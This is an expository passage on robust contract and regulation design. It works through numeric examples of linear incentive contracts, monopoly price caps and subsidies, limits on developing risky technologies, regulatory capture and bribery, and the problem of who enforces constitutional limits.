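If the factory uses the known method, it receives *ay* and spends *c*, for a profit of *ay* − *c*. It will switch to another method only if that earns at least as much, so its profit is at least *ay* − *c* whatever it does. No method has a cost below zero, so the town's payment must also be at least *ay* − *c*. For every dollar it pays, the town keeps (1 − *a*)/*a* dollars of value. With a share of one third, for example, it keeps two dollars for each dollar paid. The town is therefore sure to get, on average, at least

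(1 − *a*)/*a* × (*ay* − *c*) = (1 − *a*)(*y* − *c*/*a*).

The guarantee expands to *y* + *c* − (*ay* + *c*/*a*). The best share makes the part in brackets as small as possible, which happens when its two terms are equal, at *a* = √(*c*/*y*). Each term is then √(*cy*), so the guarantee is *y* + *c* − 2√(*cy*), or (√*y* − √*c*)².

Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that the known method costs 25 and produces a cleanup worth 100. The best share to pay the factory is √0.25, or one half, which guarantees the town ½ × (100 − 50) = 25. If the factory uses the known method, it receives 50 and spends 25, for a profit of 25, while the town keeps 50. The worst alternative for the town is a method that costs nothing and produces a cleanup worth slightly more than 50. The factory prefers this method because its half is all profit and slightly exceeds the 25 it would make from the known method. The town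 is left with about 25.

| Factory's share | Town's result with the known method | Town's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 13.75 |

If the town were certain it knew every method, it would pay the factory 25%, just enough to cover the factory's cost, and keep 75. But at that share the factory makes no profit from the known method, so it would switch to a free method even if that method produced almost nothing. Paying half instead leaves the town 25 worse off if no other method exists, but raises its guaranteed minimum from 0 to 25.

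### Why a bonus at a threshold does worse

Suppose instead that the town pays a bonus of 50 if the cleanup is worth at least 80, and nothing otherwise. If the known method always produces a cleanup worth 100, the factory again makes a profit of 25 and the town again keeps 50. But the factory may also have a free treatment that produces a cleanup worth 80 in 51% of cases and does nothing in the rest. This earns the factory an average of 25.5, so it switches. The town keeps 30 when the treatment works and nothing when it fails, an average of 15.3. If the town had paid half the value of the cleanup, the free treatment would have earned the factory only 20.4 on average, and the factory would have stayed with the known method.

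The bonus fails because it pays the factory as much for a result of 80 as for 100, so the factory looks for the cheapest gamble that sometimes reaches 80. Raising the threshold to 100 would restore the guarantee of 25 in this example. But if the known method produces 99 rather than 100, the factory can never earn the bonus with it and has no reason to use it. Under the half share, the same error lowers the guarantee only from 25 to 24.5. Ball and Kattwinkel look for this kind of gradual decline when the facts lie just outside the assumed range.

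Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The only thing the town knows about the factory's choice is the least the factory will accept. To turn that into a minimum for itself, the town needs a link between the factory's pay and its own, and a fixed ratio is the tightest link. For a contract of any other shape, Carroll finds the worst case and draws a straight line through it that is never below the original payments. Paying according to the line gives the factory at least as much at every level of output, which raises the minimum the factory will accept, and the town's guarantee does not fall. If the known actions can each produce every possible level of output, every contract with the best guarantee is linear.

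The standard theory gives very different advice. If the principal knows that the agent has only two possible actions, the best contract pays only for the one result that most strongly suggests the agent made an effort. Carroll, in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, points out that the standard contract may even pay less for higher output. A town lacks the exact knowledge of every method that it would need to write such a contract.

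The town can do even better by choosing the share at random. This helps because no single unknown method is the worst for every share. For example, the free method that does the most harm at a share of 50% produces a cleanup worth about 50. At 60%, the factory would earn 35 from the known method and only about 30 from the free one, so it would not switch. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) show that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large, and that every contract in the random mix should still be linear. But a public agency may find it hard to justify paying two identical factories different shares because of a lottery.

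### What the linear contract takes for granted

The result depends on *limited liability*, which here means that the town can never require the factory to pay it money. Without this limit, the town could let the factory keep the whole value of the cleanup in return for a fixed payment of 75. Using the known method, the factory would then earn 100 − 25 − 75 = 0, so it would just be willing to accept, and the town would get 75 whatever happened. But a factory without savings cannot pay 75 after a failed cleanup. Regulators face the same difficulty when a manufacturer can go bankrupt before paying for the harm it caused.

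The agent also must not have too much to gain from a bad action. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. If the factory could save 200 by secretly dumping waste in the river, receiving half the value of a cleanup worth 100 would not stop it. Large private gains from misconduct are often the main concern with manufacturers of dangerous products, so this restriction matters more for regulation than for ordinary employment.

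Finally, the town has to measure the result correctly and pay what it promised. If it pays the factory a share of the *measured* cleanup, the factory is rewarded as much for tampering with the gauge as for cleaning the river. The linear contract protects the town against methods it doesn't know about, but only if they affect the real result and the measured one equally. That guarantee no longer holds if an inspector takes a bribe to report cleaner water.

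### Regulating a monopoly with unknown costs and demand

A regulator often can't measure the result it cares about. When a firm is the only seller of a product, the benefit to the public depends on how much each customer values the product and on what it costs to make, and the firm knows far more about both than the regulator does. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, look for the rule with the smallest maximum regret. Their regulator observes the firm's price and the number of units it sells, and can tax or subsidise the firm. Beyond that, the regulator knows only the most that any customer would pay and that producing more never costs less.

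The regulator measures its regret against what it could have achieved with full information. It would then have made the firm produce the most efficient quantity and let it earn just enough to cover its costs, so that consumers got the whole benefit. A real regulator falls short of this if the firm produces the wrong quantity or keeps a profit. If α is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of profit, compared with a dollar of benefit to consumers, then

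regret = loss from the wrong quantity + (1 − α) × profit.

Suppose first that only consumers count, so α is 0. There are 1,000 possible customers, and none values the product at more than $100. The regulator considers a price cap of $30. If all customers value the product at $100 and it costs nothing to make, the firm sells to everyone at $30 and makes a profit of $30,000, which is also the regret. But if the firm has a fixed cost of $30,000, it has nothing to gain from producing. The customers then go without a product worth $100,000 to them that would have cost $30,000 to make, so the regret is $70,000.

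A cap of $80 reverses the problem. The regret is then $80,000 from profit in the first market and $20,000 from lost production in the second. At $50 the two regrets are equal, at $50,000 each, and Guo and Shmaya prove that no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. Under any rule, the firm's revenue has a maximum. If that maximum is high, a firm without costs can make a large profit, and if it is low, a firm with a high fixed cost will not produce.

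The rule caps *average revenue*, the amount the firm keeps per unit sold. The firm may charge $70, but it must then pay $20 per unit in tax. An ordinary price cap of $50 gives the same result and is easier to run. If the regulator values a dollar of profit at α times a dollar of consumer benefit, the cap rises to $100/(2 − α), or about $67 when α is one half.

If α is 1, the regulator cares only about *total surplus*, the combined gain of consumers and the firm. Profit then causes no regret, because a higher price only moves money from consumers to the firm. Regret comes instead from the firm selling too little, as when the ferry owner's high fare kept passengers at home. The best rule therefore pays the firm a subsidy on each unit equal to the difference between the price and $100. A firm that sells 200 units at $60 receives a subsidy of $40 on each. Since it gets $100 per unit whatever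 it charges, it has a reason to lower the price and serve more people.

The subsidy can also make the firm produce too much. It might spend $90 to make a unit that the customer values at only $60, because it receives $100. The rule limits this waste by capping the total subsidy at about $20,600 in this market. Without the cap, a firm that sold 800 units at $40 would collect $48,000 in subsidy. The waste from overproduction can't be larger than the subsidy that makes it profitable, so the cap also limits the regret. For values of α between 0 and 1, the best rule can combine the cap on average revenue with the capped subsidy. If the customers are similar enough, a price cap alone is enough, because the firm gains little by serving only the few who would pay the most.

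Guo and Shmaya compare the subsidy to *feed-in tariffs*, which guarantee producers of renewable electricity a price above the market price. Spain's tariff for solar power set off a surge of investment around 2007 to 2009, and the payments reached as much as $26.4 billion. Taxpayers objected and the government suspended the tariff. Guo and Shmaya argue that Spain should have capped the total subsidy, and note that Germany had a similar safeguard because it lowered rates if new capacity exceeded its targets. The Spanish case illustrates the risk of an uncapped subsidy, but it does not test the theory because it is a single case chosen after the fact.

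The guarantee depends on the $100 figure. If all the customers value the product at $200 instead, a price cap of $50 can prevent a firm with a fixed cost of $50,000 from supplying something worth $200,000, and the regret is $150,000. The model also assumes that a dollar of subsidy costs taxpayers a dollar, although collecting taxes has its own costs. That assumption matters for the subsidy but not for a simple price cap. The model includes only price and quantity, so the rule does not protect against a firm that saves money by making a more dangerous product.

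The regulator in the model also commits to its rule in advance and applies it honestly. A regulator who wanted to help the firm could do so while following the formula, by claiming that profit deserves the same weight as consumers' benefit. That alone would raise the cap on average revenue from $50 to $100. Inflating the estimate of the most that customers would pay would have a similar effect, and outsiders would struggle to prove that either judgment was dishonest.

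### Limiting a technology that may be dangerous

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that develops a new technology, which is either beneficial or harmful, and chooses how far to take it. The level of development might represent the number of people who use a new financial product, the progress of research in synthetic biology, or the computing power used to train an AI model. Development is irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it.

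The firm and the regulator begin with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is beneficial. The firm then learns more in private as it develops the technology, and it can stop at any level of development. The regulator does not know whether the firm will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly. The regulator can set a tax or a subsidy for each level, but can't make the amount depend on whether the technology is harmful. Given the same evidence, the firm always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would suffer much of the harm.

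The rule with the best guarantee charges the firm a fixed fee to begin, then lets it develop the technology as it likes, with no further tax, up to a hard limit. The proof compares every rule with the case in which the firm learns nothing.

1. The firm might learn nothing, so no rule can guarantee the regulator more than the best it could get in that case. The limit and the fee are the ones that would be best if the firm learned nothing.
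2. The fee equals what the firm expects to gain by going straight to the limit. The firm is always free to ignore what it learns and do that, so it is willing to take part whatever it may learn.
3. If the firm stops before the limit, it does so because it has become pessimistic, since no tax is pushing it to stop. The regulator is more cautious, so with the same information it would also want to stop.
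4. If the firm reaches the limit, it has gone exactly as far as it would have gone without learning anything.

The firm's learning therefore never leaves the regulator worse off, on average, than if the firm had learned nothing. A tax that increased during development could invalidate the third step, because the firm might stop development to avoid the tax when the regulator would want it to continue.

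This example follows the form of one by Koh and Sanguanmoo, but with invented numbers. The technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, the firm and the public each gain 1 per level. If it is harmful, each loses 1 per level, and the public also loses 0.05 times the square of the level. The firm expects to gain 0.6 per level, so it never wants to stop. At level *l*, the public expects to gain 0.6*l* − 0.01*l*², which is highest at level 30 and falls to zero at level 60.

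In this example, the rule sets the limit at 60 and the fee at 36. The public expects no net benefit from the technology at that level, so the regulator's entire gain is the fee. This happens because the regulator in the model values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of safety. If the technology is harmful, the public loses 240 at level 60, compared with 75 at level 30.

Koh and Sanguanmoo changed this assumption in a version dated November 2025. Revenue no longer counts as a benefit, and the rule they recommend charges no fee. It lets the manufacturer choose freely up to the limit that is best for the public, which is 30 in the example. This version is easier to defend for a regulator responsible for public safety.

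### Why other rules can fail so badly

A hard limit stops even a firm with excellent evidence that its technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo still defend it, by working out what kind of learning would do the most damage under other rules. In the worst case, the firm learns only from bad news, such as an accident. As long as nothing goes wrong, it becomes a little more confident, just enough to continue, although the regulator would stop at the same level of confidence. They call this state "weak optimism". Such a firm always develops a beneficial technology fully, but it often takes a harmful one much too far before the bad news arrives.

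As a simplified example of how the losses can grow, suppose that half of the remaining hidden dangers come to light at each step. The chance that the technology is harmful and nobody has noticed then halves with each step. If the firm's own loss from a disaster doubles with each step, its expected loss stays the same and it may as well continue. But if the public's loss triples with each step, its expected loss grows by half each time, reaching about 58 times its starting value after 10 steps and more than 3,300 times after 20.

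Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a similar result for a firm and a regulator who both dislike risk. Let *f* and *r* measure how strongly the firm and the regulator dislike it. Under the bad-news process in their example, the chance that the firm reaches level *l* with a harmful technology shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−2*fl*), while the regulator's loss at that level grows in proportion to *e*^(*rl*). If *r* is more than twice *f*, the growth outpaces the shrinkage, and without a limit on development the expected loss has no bound. (The paper also prints the condition with the 2 on the wrong side, but the calculation requires this version.)

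A constant tax per level does not cap the loss. The sooner bad news would arrive, the more confident a firm is when it has heard none, and it may be confident enough to pay the tax and continue. A tax that rises steeply enough does cap the loss, and a hard limit is the extreme case. The limit has to apply to firms with good reason for confidence as well as to those with little, because the regulator sees only that a firm wants to continue.

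These results show how bad outcomes can get, but not how often they get that bad. But bad-news learning plausibly describes technologies whose harms are rare and very large, such as an engineered pathogen. Years without an accident are some evidence that such a technology is safe, although a dangerous one could also go years before its first accident.

Koh and Sanguanmoo object to letting the firm proceed and making it pay for any harm afterwards, because the harm may appear only in the distant future and the firm may be unable to pay for it. The later version of their paper adds that the regulator can learn whether a technology is harmful only if somebody develops it far enough, which may be what the regulator wanted to prevent.

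### Limits that move as the regulator learns

A permanent limit would also block technologies that later evidence showed to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore extend the model to a regulator who learns during development, though never more than the firm knows. The best guarantee comes from a limit that follows the regulator's own beliefs, rising with reassuring evidence and falling with worrying evidence. The firm's confidence doesn't change the limit unless the firm can show the regulator evidence for it. A regulator with good scientists of its own can therefore allow more development without giving up the guarantee.

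In the 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo give two further reasons to prefer a moving limit with no tax below it. First, many other rules have the same guarantee, but the moving limit does at least as well as each of them in every case, and better in some, except for rules that switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding further development. Second, the regulator never has a reason to abandon the moving limit partway. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that it too would have wanted development to stop by then, so the firm can't win a looser rule by pausing. Under any other rule with the best guarantee, the regulator would be tempted to change the rule later.

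Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to *regulatory sandboxes*, which let firms test new products on a limited scale. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology. The theory gives a reason why sandboxes might work, but Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that little is known about how well sandboxes do work.

In these models, nobody learns anything while development stands still. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) lets the firm learn from the passage of time as well as from scaling up. Scaling up may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as new information arrives.

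All of these guarantees are narrower than "worst case" suggests. They cover anything the firm might learn, and the 2025 version also covers different attitudes to risk by the firm, but they depend on the initial estimate of danger being correct. In the example with a limit of 30, the public can expect to gain 9 if the technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial, but to lose 22.5 if the true chance is 50%. The guarantees also require the firm to be bolder than the regulator. A more timid firm, perhaps one that feared lawsuits, might stop a useful technology too early, and the third step of the proof would fail.

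The regulator must be able to see how far development has gone and have the power to stop it. Mathematically, the hard limit is an infinite tax. In practice, it is a penalty so large that no firm would choose to pay it, but a firm that can hide its work or move it abroad may never face that penalty.

Another assumption of the models is that the regulator wants what the public wants. The moving limit depends on this more than a fixed one does, because it moves with the regulator's beliefs, which nobody else can observe directly. A regulator who hoped for a job at the firm could claim to be growing more confident in the technology and raise the limit each time the firm came close to it. A limit fixed by law would be harder to abuse this way, but it would stay the same even after honest evidence had shown the technology to be safe.

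## How can a rule restrain a regulator who sides with the industry?

Limiting a benevolent regulator's powers usually can't improve its decisions and may make them worse. The regulator could already choose to do whatever the limit requires, so the limit changes its decision only by blocking a better one. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, call such limits a "self-mutilation", yet real regulators face many of them. Regulators may oversee only some industries, and they have to hold hearings and publish what they learn. In the United States, the agencies that regulated electricity and telephone companies could set prices but could not pay the companies. Laffont and Tirole conclude that such limits make sense only if the designer mistrusts the regulator.

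They allow one exception, for promises that even a benevolent regulator can't be relied on to keep. Suppose a firm could cut its costs with a lot of hard work. A regulator who cares about customers would respond by lowering the firm's price the next year. The firm expects this, so it doesn't do the work. A law that freezes the price for five years can leave everyone better off.

### The constitution as an incomplete contract

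Nobody can write a constitution that says what to do in every situation. If someone could, a court could enforce it and the regulator would need no discretion. Laffont and Tirole therefore treat a constitution as an *incomplete contract*, which leaves some situations out and settles who decides when they come up. They borrow the idea from research on companies. If a contract between two companies doesn't cover what to do when a machine breaks down, the machine's owner decides. Similarly, a regulator with a vague mandate decides whatever the law leaves open, but the designer can restrict in advance which tools the regulator may use.

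### Two mandates for a water company

Laffont and Tirole's model has four parties: the founders who write the rules, a regulator, a monopoly firm and its customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm is a water company that sells about 20,000 units a year and spends $1 pumping each unit. Its fixed cost for pipes and machinery is equally likely to be $60,000 or $100,000 a year. Only the company and the regulator know which it is.

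Under a *broad mandate*, the regulator sets the price and can also pay the company out of taxes. The best price is about $1 a unit, the cost of pumping, so that customers can buy all the water they value at more than that. Taxpayers cover the fixed cost. A *narrow mandate* forbids payments to the company, so the price has to cover all its costs. The price must be about $4 if the fixed cost is $60,000 and $6 if it is $100,000. Some customers will use less water than they would at $1, which is wasteful, so the broad mandate is clearly better if the regulator is benevolent.

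Now suppose the regulator is willing to report a fixed cost of $100,000 when it could be $60,000. The managers can then work less hard and let spending rise to $100,000, so the company's accounts match the report. Say this is worth $20,000 a year to them. They gain the same amount under both mandates, so the narrow mandate doesn't reduce their incentive to capture the regulator.

The mandates differ in who loses money when the regulator lies, which in the model happens whenever there is something to gain. Under the broad mandate, water still costs $1, so customers have no reason to investigate. The extra $40,000 comes from taxpayers, each of whom loses too little to look into it. Under the narrow mandate, customers pay $6 instead of $4 and lose about $40,000 in total, so a consumer group has a good reason to check the company's true costs.

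Suppose an investigation costs the customers $8,000 and always produces proof that a court will accept. If customers investigated every report of a high cost, the regulator would never lie and the investigations would waste money, but if they never investigated, the regulator would always lie. In equilibrium, customers investigate some reports and the regulator lies some of the time. Customers are indifferent about investigating when one report in five is false, because the expected gain of 0.2 × $40,000 equals the $8,000 cost. This happens if the regulator lies in a quarter of the cases where the cost is actually low. If an investigation cost only $2,000, the regulator would lie in about 5% of those cases.

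The founders could also give the regulator a generous salary and take it away if customers prove a lie. In this model, a higher salary lets customers investigate less often but doesn't reduce lying. Suppose the company can pay the regulator a bribe worth $10,000. With a salary of $10,000, customers have to investigate half of the high-cost reports to make the regulator indifferent between lying and telling the truth. With a salary of $30,000, they only have to investigate a quarter.

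Subsidising the investigations reduces lying. If the state paid $6,000 of the $8,000, customers would act as if an investigation cost $2,000, and the regulator would lie in 5% of the low-cost cases instead of 25%. The US Congress and local legislatures have funded such programmes. Laffont and Tirole find them worthwhile if raising taxes does little economic damage, but not if it does a lot.

### When the narrow mandate is better

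The narrow mandate makes water too expensive even when the regulator is honest. If the fixed cost could only be $99,000 or $100,000, a corrupt regulator could misstate it by at most $1,000, and the broad mandate would still be better. The narrow mandate can be better if the possible lie is large and customers can investigate cheaply.

The narrow mandate also does better, in this version of the model, when bribes are wasteful. Laffont and Tirole count the regulator's welfare as part of society's, so a bribe that reaches the regulator intact is partly a transfer, while one spent mostly on disguising the payment is a loss to everyone. The regulator takes bribes at every opportunity under the broad mandate, so more money is wasted. But this result depends on there being no public auditors to watch the regulator under the broad mandate. It can also change if the uncertainty is about the cost per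 unit rather than the fixed cost, since the company's gain from lying then differs between the mandates.

Sometimes having no regulator is better than either mandate. Suppose every customer would buy the same amount of water at any price up to $10. An unregulated company would charge $10 and sell just as much as at a lower price, and its managers would work hard because the company keeps what they save. Nobody would spend anything on bribes or investigations. This is a good result only if the designer doesn't mind how much of the customers' money goes to the company, and many designers would mind.

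Laffont and Tirole say they want to explain why some governments ban payments to firms, not to defend the ban. Their explanation may be more useful than the ban, because it suggests writing rules so that people who can investigate a regulator's misconduct lose money from it. A law could instead pay people for exposing misconduct, but it would have to set the reward before anyone knew what they would find. A reward large enough for exposing inflated water prices would be far too large for finding that an agency buys the wrong brand of pencils. Under the narrow mandate, customers gain more from exposing a larger overcharge, so nobody has to set a reward.

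### Collusion-proof rules

A designer can also try to make bribery unprofitable. A rule is *collusion-proof* if the regulator and the firm can't find a side deal that both prefer to following the rule. Suppose a regulator finds proof of misconduct, and keeping it quiet is worth $100,000 to the firm. If disguising a bribe uses up a fifth of the money, the regulator can receive at most $80,000. A reward of $80,000 for handing over the proof is therefore enough to make the rule collusion-proof.

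The "bribe" in these models can be any favour, including a future job or a campaign contribution. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) notes that economists often see jobs and direct bribes as substitutes. If so, banning one may just lead firms to use the other, and the reward has to beat whichever favour is cheapest to provide.

Another way to make a rule collusion-proof is to reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000) models a firm that gains by passing itself off as a high-cost producer. If the rule lets high-cost firms produce less, the firm gains less by posing as one, so a smaller reward will keep the regulator honest. The drawback is that the public gets less of the product whenever the firm's costs really are high.

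Economists often consider only collusion-proof rules, reasoning that the designer could usually pay the regulator as much as the firm would and get the truth in return. This reasoning is weaker when some regulators are more corruptible than others. If only one regulator in fifty would take a bribe, paying all fifty enough to refuse bribes may cost more than the occasional corrupt decision.

### Dividing the evidence between two regulators

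Rewards for regulators are expensive, but *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing the work can make them cheaper. The paper's model splits the tasks of regulation and the means of monitoring the firm among several regulators, all willing to take bribes. Each regulator then has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them can make collusion easier to prevent.

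Laffont's later paper has a simpler model of the same idea. Suppose a firm has something to hide, and two independent tests each have a 50% chance of proving it. Suppose also that the firm would pay up to $100,000 for silence, and that none of the bribe is lost in disguising it. A single regulator who runs both tests finds proof 75% of the time. To match the bribe, the state must reward the regulator $100,000 each time, so it expects to pay $75,000.

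If each test goes to a different regulator, one who finds proof can sell silence only if the other has found nothing, because otherwise the truth will come out anyway. The chance of that is 50%, so the expected bribe is $50,000, and a reward of $50,000 is enough. Each regulator finds proof half the time, so the state expects to pay each $25,000, or $50,000 in total.

If the two tests always gave the same result, the state would not have to pay, since each regulator would know that the other had the proof too. But both regulators might keep quiet because each expects the other to. The state can guard against this by paying $100,000 to a regulator who is the only one to report proof, and nothing if both report it. With independent tests, the expected cost is still $50,000.

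These savings depend on the two regulators not working together. If they can compare results before dealing with the firm, they can sell their silence jointly, and the expected cost goes back up to $75,000. Laffont calls this the major weakness of such arguments. The problem is worse if the regulators also supervise each other, because each can then easily reward the other for staying silent.

### Separating inspectors from accident investigators

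Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, apply the idea to dangerous activities, where officials can check a firm before an accident or investigate it afterwards. Taking care costs the firm money but makes an accident less likely. The firm receives a reward unless an accident happens or an inspector proves that it was careless. The reward could be a cash payment, a good reputation or gentler regulation in future. After an accident, the firm has no assets left for the state to seize.

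In this model, investigating accidents is pointless if officials are honest, because the firm has nothing left to lose. It is also pointless if one corruptible agency handles both inspections and investigations. Investigations become worthwhile only when a separate body carries them out, because that body can discover that the firm bribed the inspector.

The argument depends on large bribes being disproportionately hard to hide. Suppose the cost of hiding a bribe is the square of its size. One payment of 10 then costs 100 to hide, but two payments of 5 cost 25 each, or 50 in total. An official who inspects a factory and later investigates its accidents meets the firm twice and can take the money in two parts, which makes the official cheaper to corrupt than one who meets the firm once.

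In the model, the firm promises payments that depend on what happens later. Suppose the inspector's silence is worth 10 to a careless firm on average, and the cost of hiding a bribe is one-fiftieth of the square of the bribe. If the same agency would investigate any accident, it can promise to stay silent whatever happens. The firm can then pay 10 in every case, of which 2 is spent on hiding the bribe and 8 reaches the inspector. To prevent this, the state has to offer the inspector a reward of 8.

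Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a separate investigator will uncover both the carelessness and the bribe. The firm gains nothing by paying in those cases, because the inspector would lose the money. It can offer 12.5 in the other 80% of cases, which still averages 10. But hiding a bribe of 12.5 costs 3.125, so the inspector receives 9.375, or 7.5 on average. The state can therefore lower the reward from 8 to 7.5. If hiding a bribe always cost one-fifth of its value, the inspector would expect 8 either way and the separate investigator would save the state nothing.

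It seems plausible that large bribes are harder to hide, partly because a company may struggle to take large sums out of its accounts. But the saving in this example is small, and it has to cover the cost of a second agency. Hiriart and colleagues also expect separation to increase budgets, because investigations become more frequent and inspections often do too.

So far, the inspector and the firm expect the investigator to be honest. Hiriart and colleagues also consider a firm that plans to bribe both officials. The state then has to reward the investigator as well, so separation may no longer be worthwhile. It is still worthwhile if inspections before accidents are frequent enough, because the state then saves more on the inspector's reward than it spends on the investigator's.

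Canada made a change of this kind in air safety. Its Department of Transport set safety standards, licensed airlines and crews, ran airports and air traffic control, and also investigated accidents, so it could end up investigating its own failures. After growing concern about the department's independence, the government created the Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy did the opposite at its nuclear sites, merging the office that gave safety guidance with the one that did oversight. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise, but they don't report whether safety changed in either case.

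### The case against dividing authority

Two agencies need two sets of staff, and they may work against each other. In *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011), two regulators oversee one firm. If they don't fully coordinate, they monitor the firm more in total but also tolerate higher costs. Laffont writes that poorer countries might gain the most from dividing authority, because bribes are easier to pay there, but that these countries are also short of trained regulators, and that those they have may collude more easily.

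A more serious objection is that several corrupt officials may together charge more in bribes than one would. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that corruption is very high where a weak government doesn't control its agencies, because each official sets a bribe without caring how it affects the others' takings.

Suppose 12 trucks a day would use a road if it were free, and every $10 in bribes per trip deters one of them. A single official who controls the road does best by charging $60, which brings in $360 from six trucks. If two officials instead run separate checkpoints that every truck must pass, each does best by charging $40 when the other does the same. A trip then costs $80 in bribes, only four trucks travel, and the officials collect $320 between them. If the officials coordinated and charged $60 in total, drivers would pay less per trip and the officials would collect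 more.

Olken and Barron (2007), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, found evidence of this in Indonesia. Their surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments, averaging about $40 a trip, or 13% of the cost of the journey. During the study, the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement, so many checkpoints there closed. In the neighbouring province, where nothing else had changed, officials raised the average bribe by roughly 5% to 8% for every 10% fall in the number of checkpoints on a route. Fully coordinated officials would have raised it by about 10%, and officials who ignored the number of checkpoints would not have raised it at all. The trucking firms had agreed to take part, so they may not be typical, but watching payments is more reliable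 than asking drivers to recall them. Drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw.

Hiriart and colleagues reply that Shleifer and Vishny take the opportunity for bribery as given and don't ask how the state could respond, for instance by rewarding honest officials. The reply is fair for governments that can pay and enforce such rewards, but less so for the weak governments Shleifer and Vishny had in mind.

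The two sides also assume that officials have different powers. At the checkpoints, each official could block a truck, so every extra official added another bribe. In Laffont's model, each regulator can expose the firm, so an extra regulator makes the others' silence less valuable. A designer can add people who expose misconduct without adding people who can block a product. Rule S for the risky machine does this, because the investigator publishes evidence but only the regulator decides. It also matters whether a firm needs every official's approval or can choose between officials. Olken points out in *Corruption Lecture* that if a firm can get the same permit from either of two officials, competition between them can drive the bribe down to zero. That helps an honest applicant, but it would also make it cheap to get a dangerous product approved.

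A second approval may be worth requiring for dangerous products, even if it leads to a second bribe. Laffont cites work by Susan Rose-Ackerman and Roger Congleton, who argued that it may be best to increase the number of people a firm has to bribe. A second approval also protects against honest mistakes. Suppose each regulator independently approves 20% of bad products and rejects 20% of good ones. If a product needs both approvals, 4% of bad products get through and 36% of good ones fail. If it needs only one, those rates are reversed, with 36% of bad products getting through and 4% of good ones failing. Requiring both approvals makes sense when bad products are common and do great harm.

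### What the courts need to know

All these models rely on *hard evidence*, which is proof that a court can check and nobody can forge, though an official can hide it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, what the customers find is hard evidence, but the regulator's own report is not. The courts don't look for misconduct. They overturn a decision only if someone brings them proof that it broke the rules, so if the customers find nothing, the regulator's decision stands. The models assume that the courts are honest.

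Rewards for catching misconduct are much riskier if officials can forge evidence. An inspector who earns $80,000 for proving that a firm was careless could frame a careful one, or demand money not to. Hiriart and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which an inspector can make proof of care look like proof of carelessness. Any large reward for reporting carelessness must then also go to inspectors who report that a firm was careful, or they would have a reason to lie.

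Evidence is also often incomplete, as when a consumer group can show only that a company's costs are probably lower than the regulator reported. Laffont and Tirole suggest that if courts accepted weaker evidence, customers would investigate more, but the courts would also overturn correct decisions more often. They do not work out which standard of evidence would be best.

Capture is harder to fit into these models when it comes from an outlook the regulator shares with the industry, because there is no payment for an investigator to find and no lie for a court to punish. A reward for reporting misconduct does little if the regulator doesn't recognise the misconduct. A separate investigator can still help by publishing test results, provided that the investigator doesn't share that outlook.

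## Who makes the enforcers obey the rules?

A consumer group that proves a regulator lied still needs a court to act on the proof, and a legal speed limit protects bystanders only if somebody enforces it. Farrant argues in four steps that this need for an enforcer undermines worst-case design.

1. A limit on officials protects the public only if someone enforces it.
2. The enforcer is a person or a body of people, with motives like anyone else's.
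3. Worst-case design tells the designer not to rely on anyone's good motives.
4. A designer who expects the limit to hold is relying on the enforcer's good motives.

A designer who expects officials to behave badly is still trusting whoever makes them obey the rules. Farrant finds this trust in a graph that Levy used to compare two institutions. One does very well if officials are public-spirited and very badly if they aren't, while the other, which has constitutional limits, does tolerably in both cases. Farrant replies that Levy can expect a tolerable result from bad officials only by assuming that someone public-spirited enforces the limits.

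Brennan and Buchanan compared constitutional limits to a railing at the edge of a cliff and a fence around a dog. Unlike a railing, however, constitutional limits need someone to enforce them, and Farrant notes that Brennan and Buchanan called enforceability a crucial assumption of their theory.

Levy also described constitutional limits as insurance against bad officials. In the example of the risky machine, the speed limit (Rule F) gives a result 60 units worse than the regulator's discretion (Rule D) when everyone is benevolent, but 230 units better when both the manufacturer and the regulator are bad. If the court enforces the limit only half the time, and the result is as bad as under Rule D the rest of the time, F's average advantage when both are bad falls to 115 units. If only those two cases can occur, F is better than D on average when the chance that both parties are bad exceeds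 21% with a reliable court, or 34% with the unreliable one.

The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Farrant quotes, thought it naive to believe that specific provisions can bind a government, because "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded". Mill similarly wrote in 1861 that political checks no more work by themselves than a bridle steers a horse without a rider. If the people doing the checking are as corrupt as the people they check, and the public pays no attention, even the best procedures will do little good.

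Farrant quotes this passage but stops just before Mill adds that "a good apparatus is always preferable to a bad". Mill's example is publicity, which achieves nothing if people won't look at what officials do, but they can't look without it. Farrant similarly concludes that good rules and good people are complements, so neither can fully replace the other.

The objection is sound against Buchanan's hope that good rules would make the character of officials almost trivial, but it doesn't show that limits are useless. Enforcing a limit may take much less virtue than using discretion well. Rule D requires the regulator to decide honestly whether a machine is safe, while Rule F only requires a judge to compare a measured speed with a number in the law.

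### Reforms that depend on the institutions they distrust

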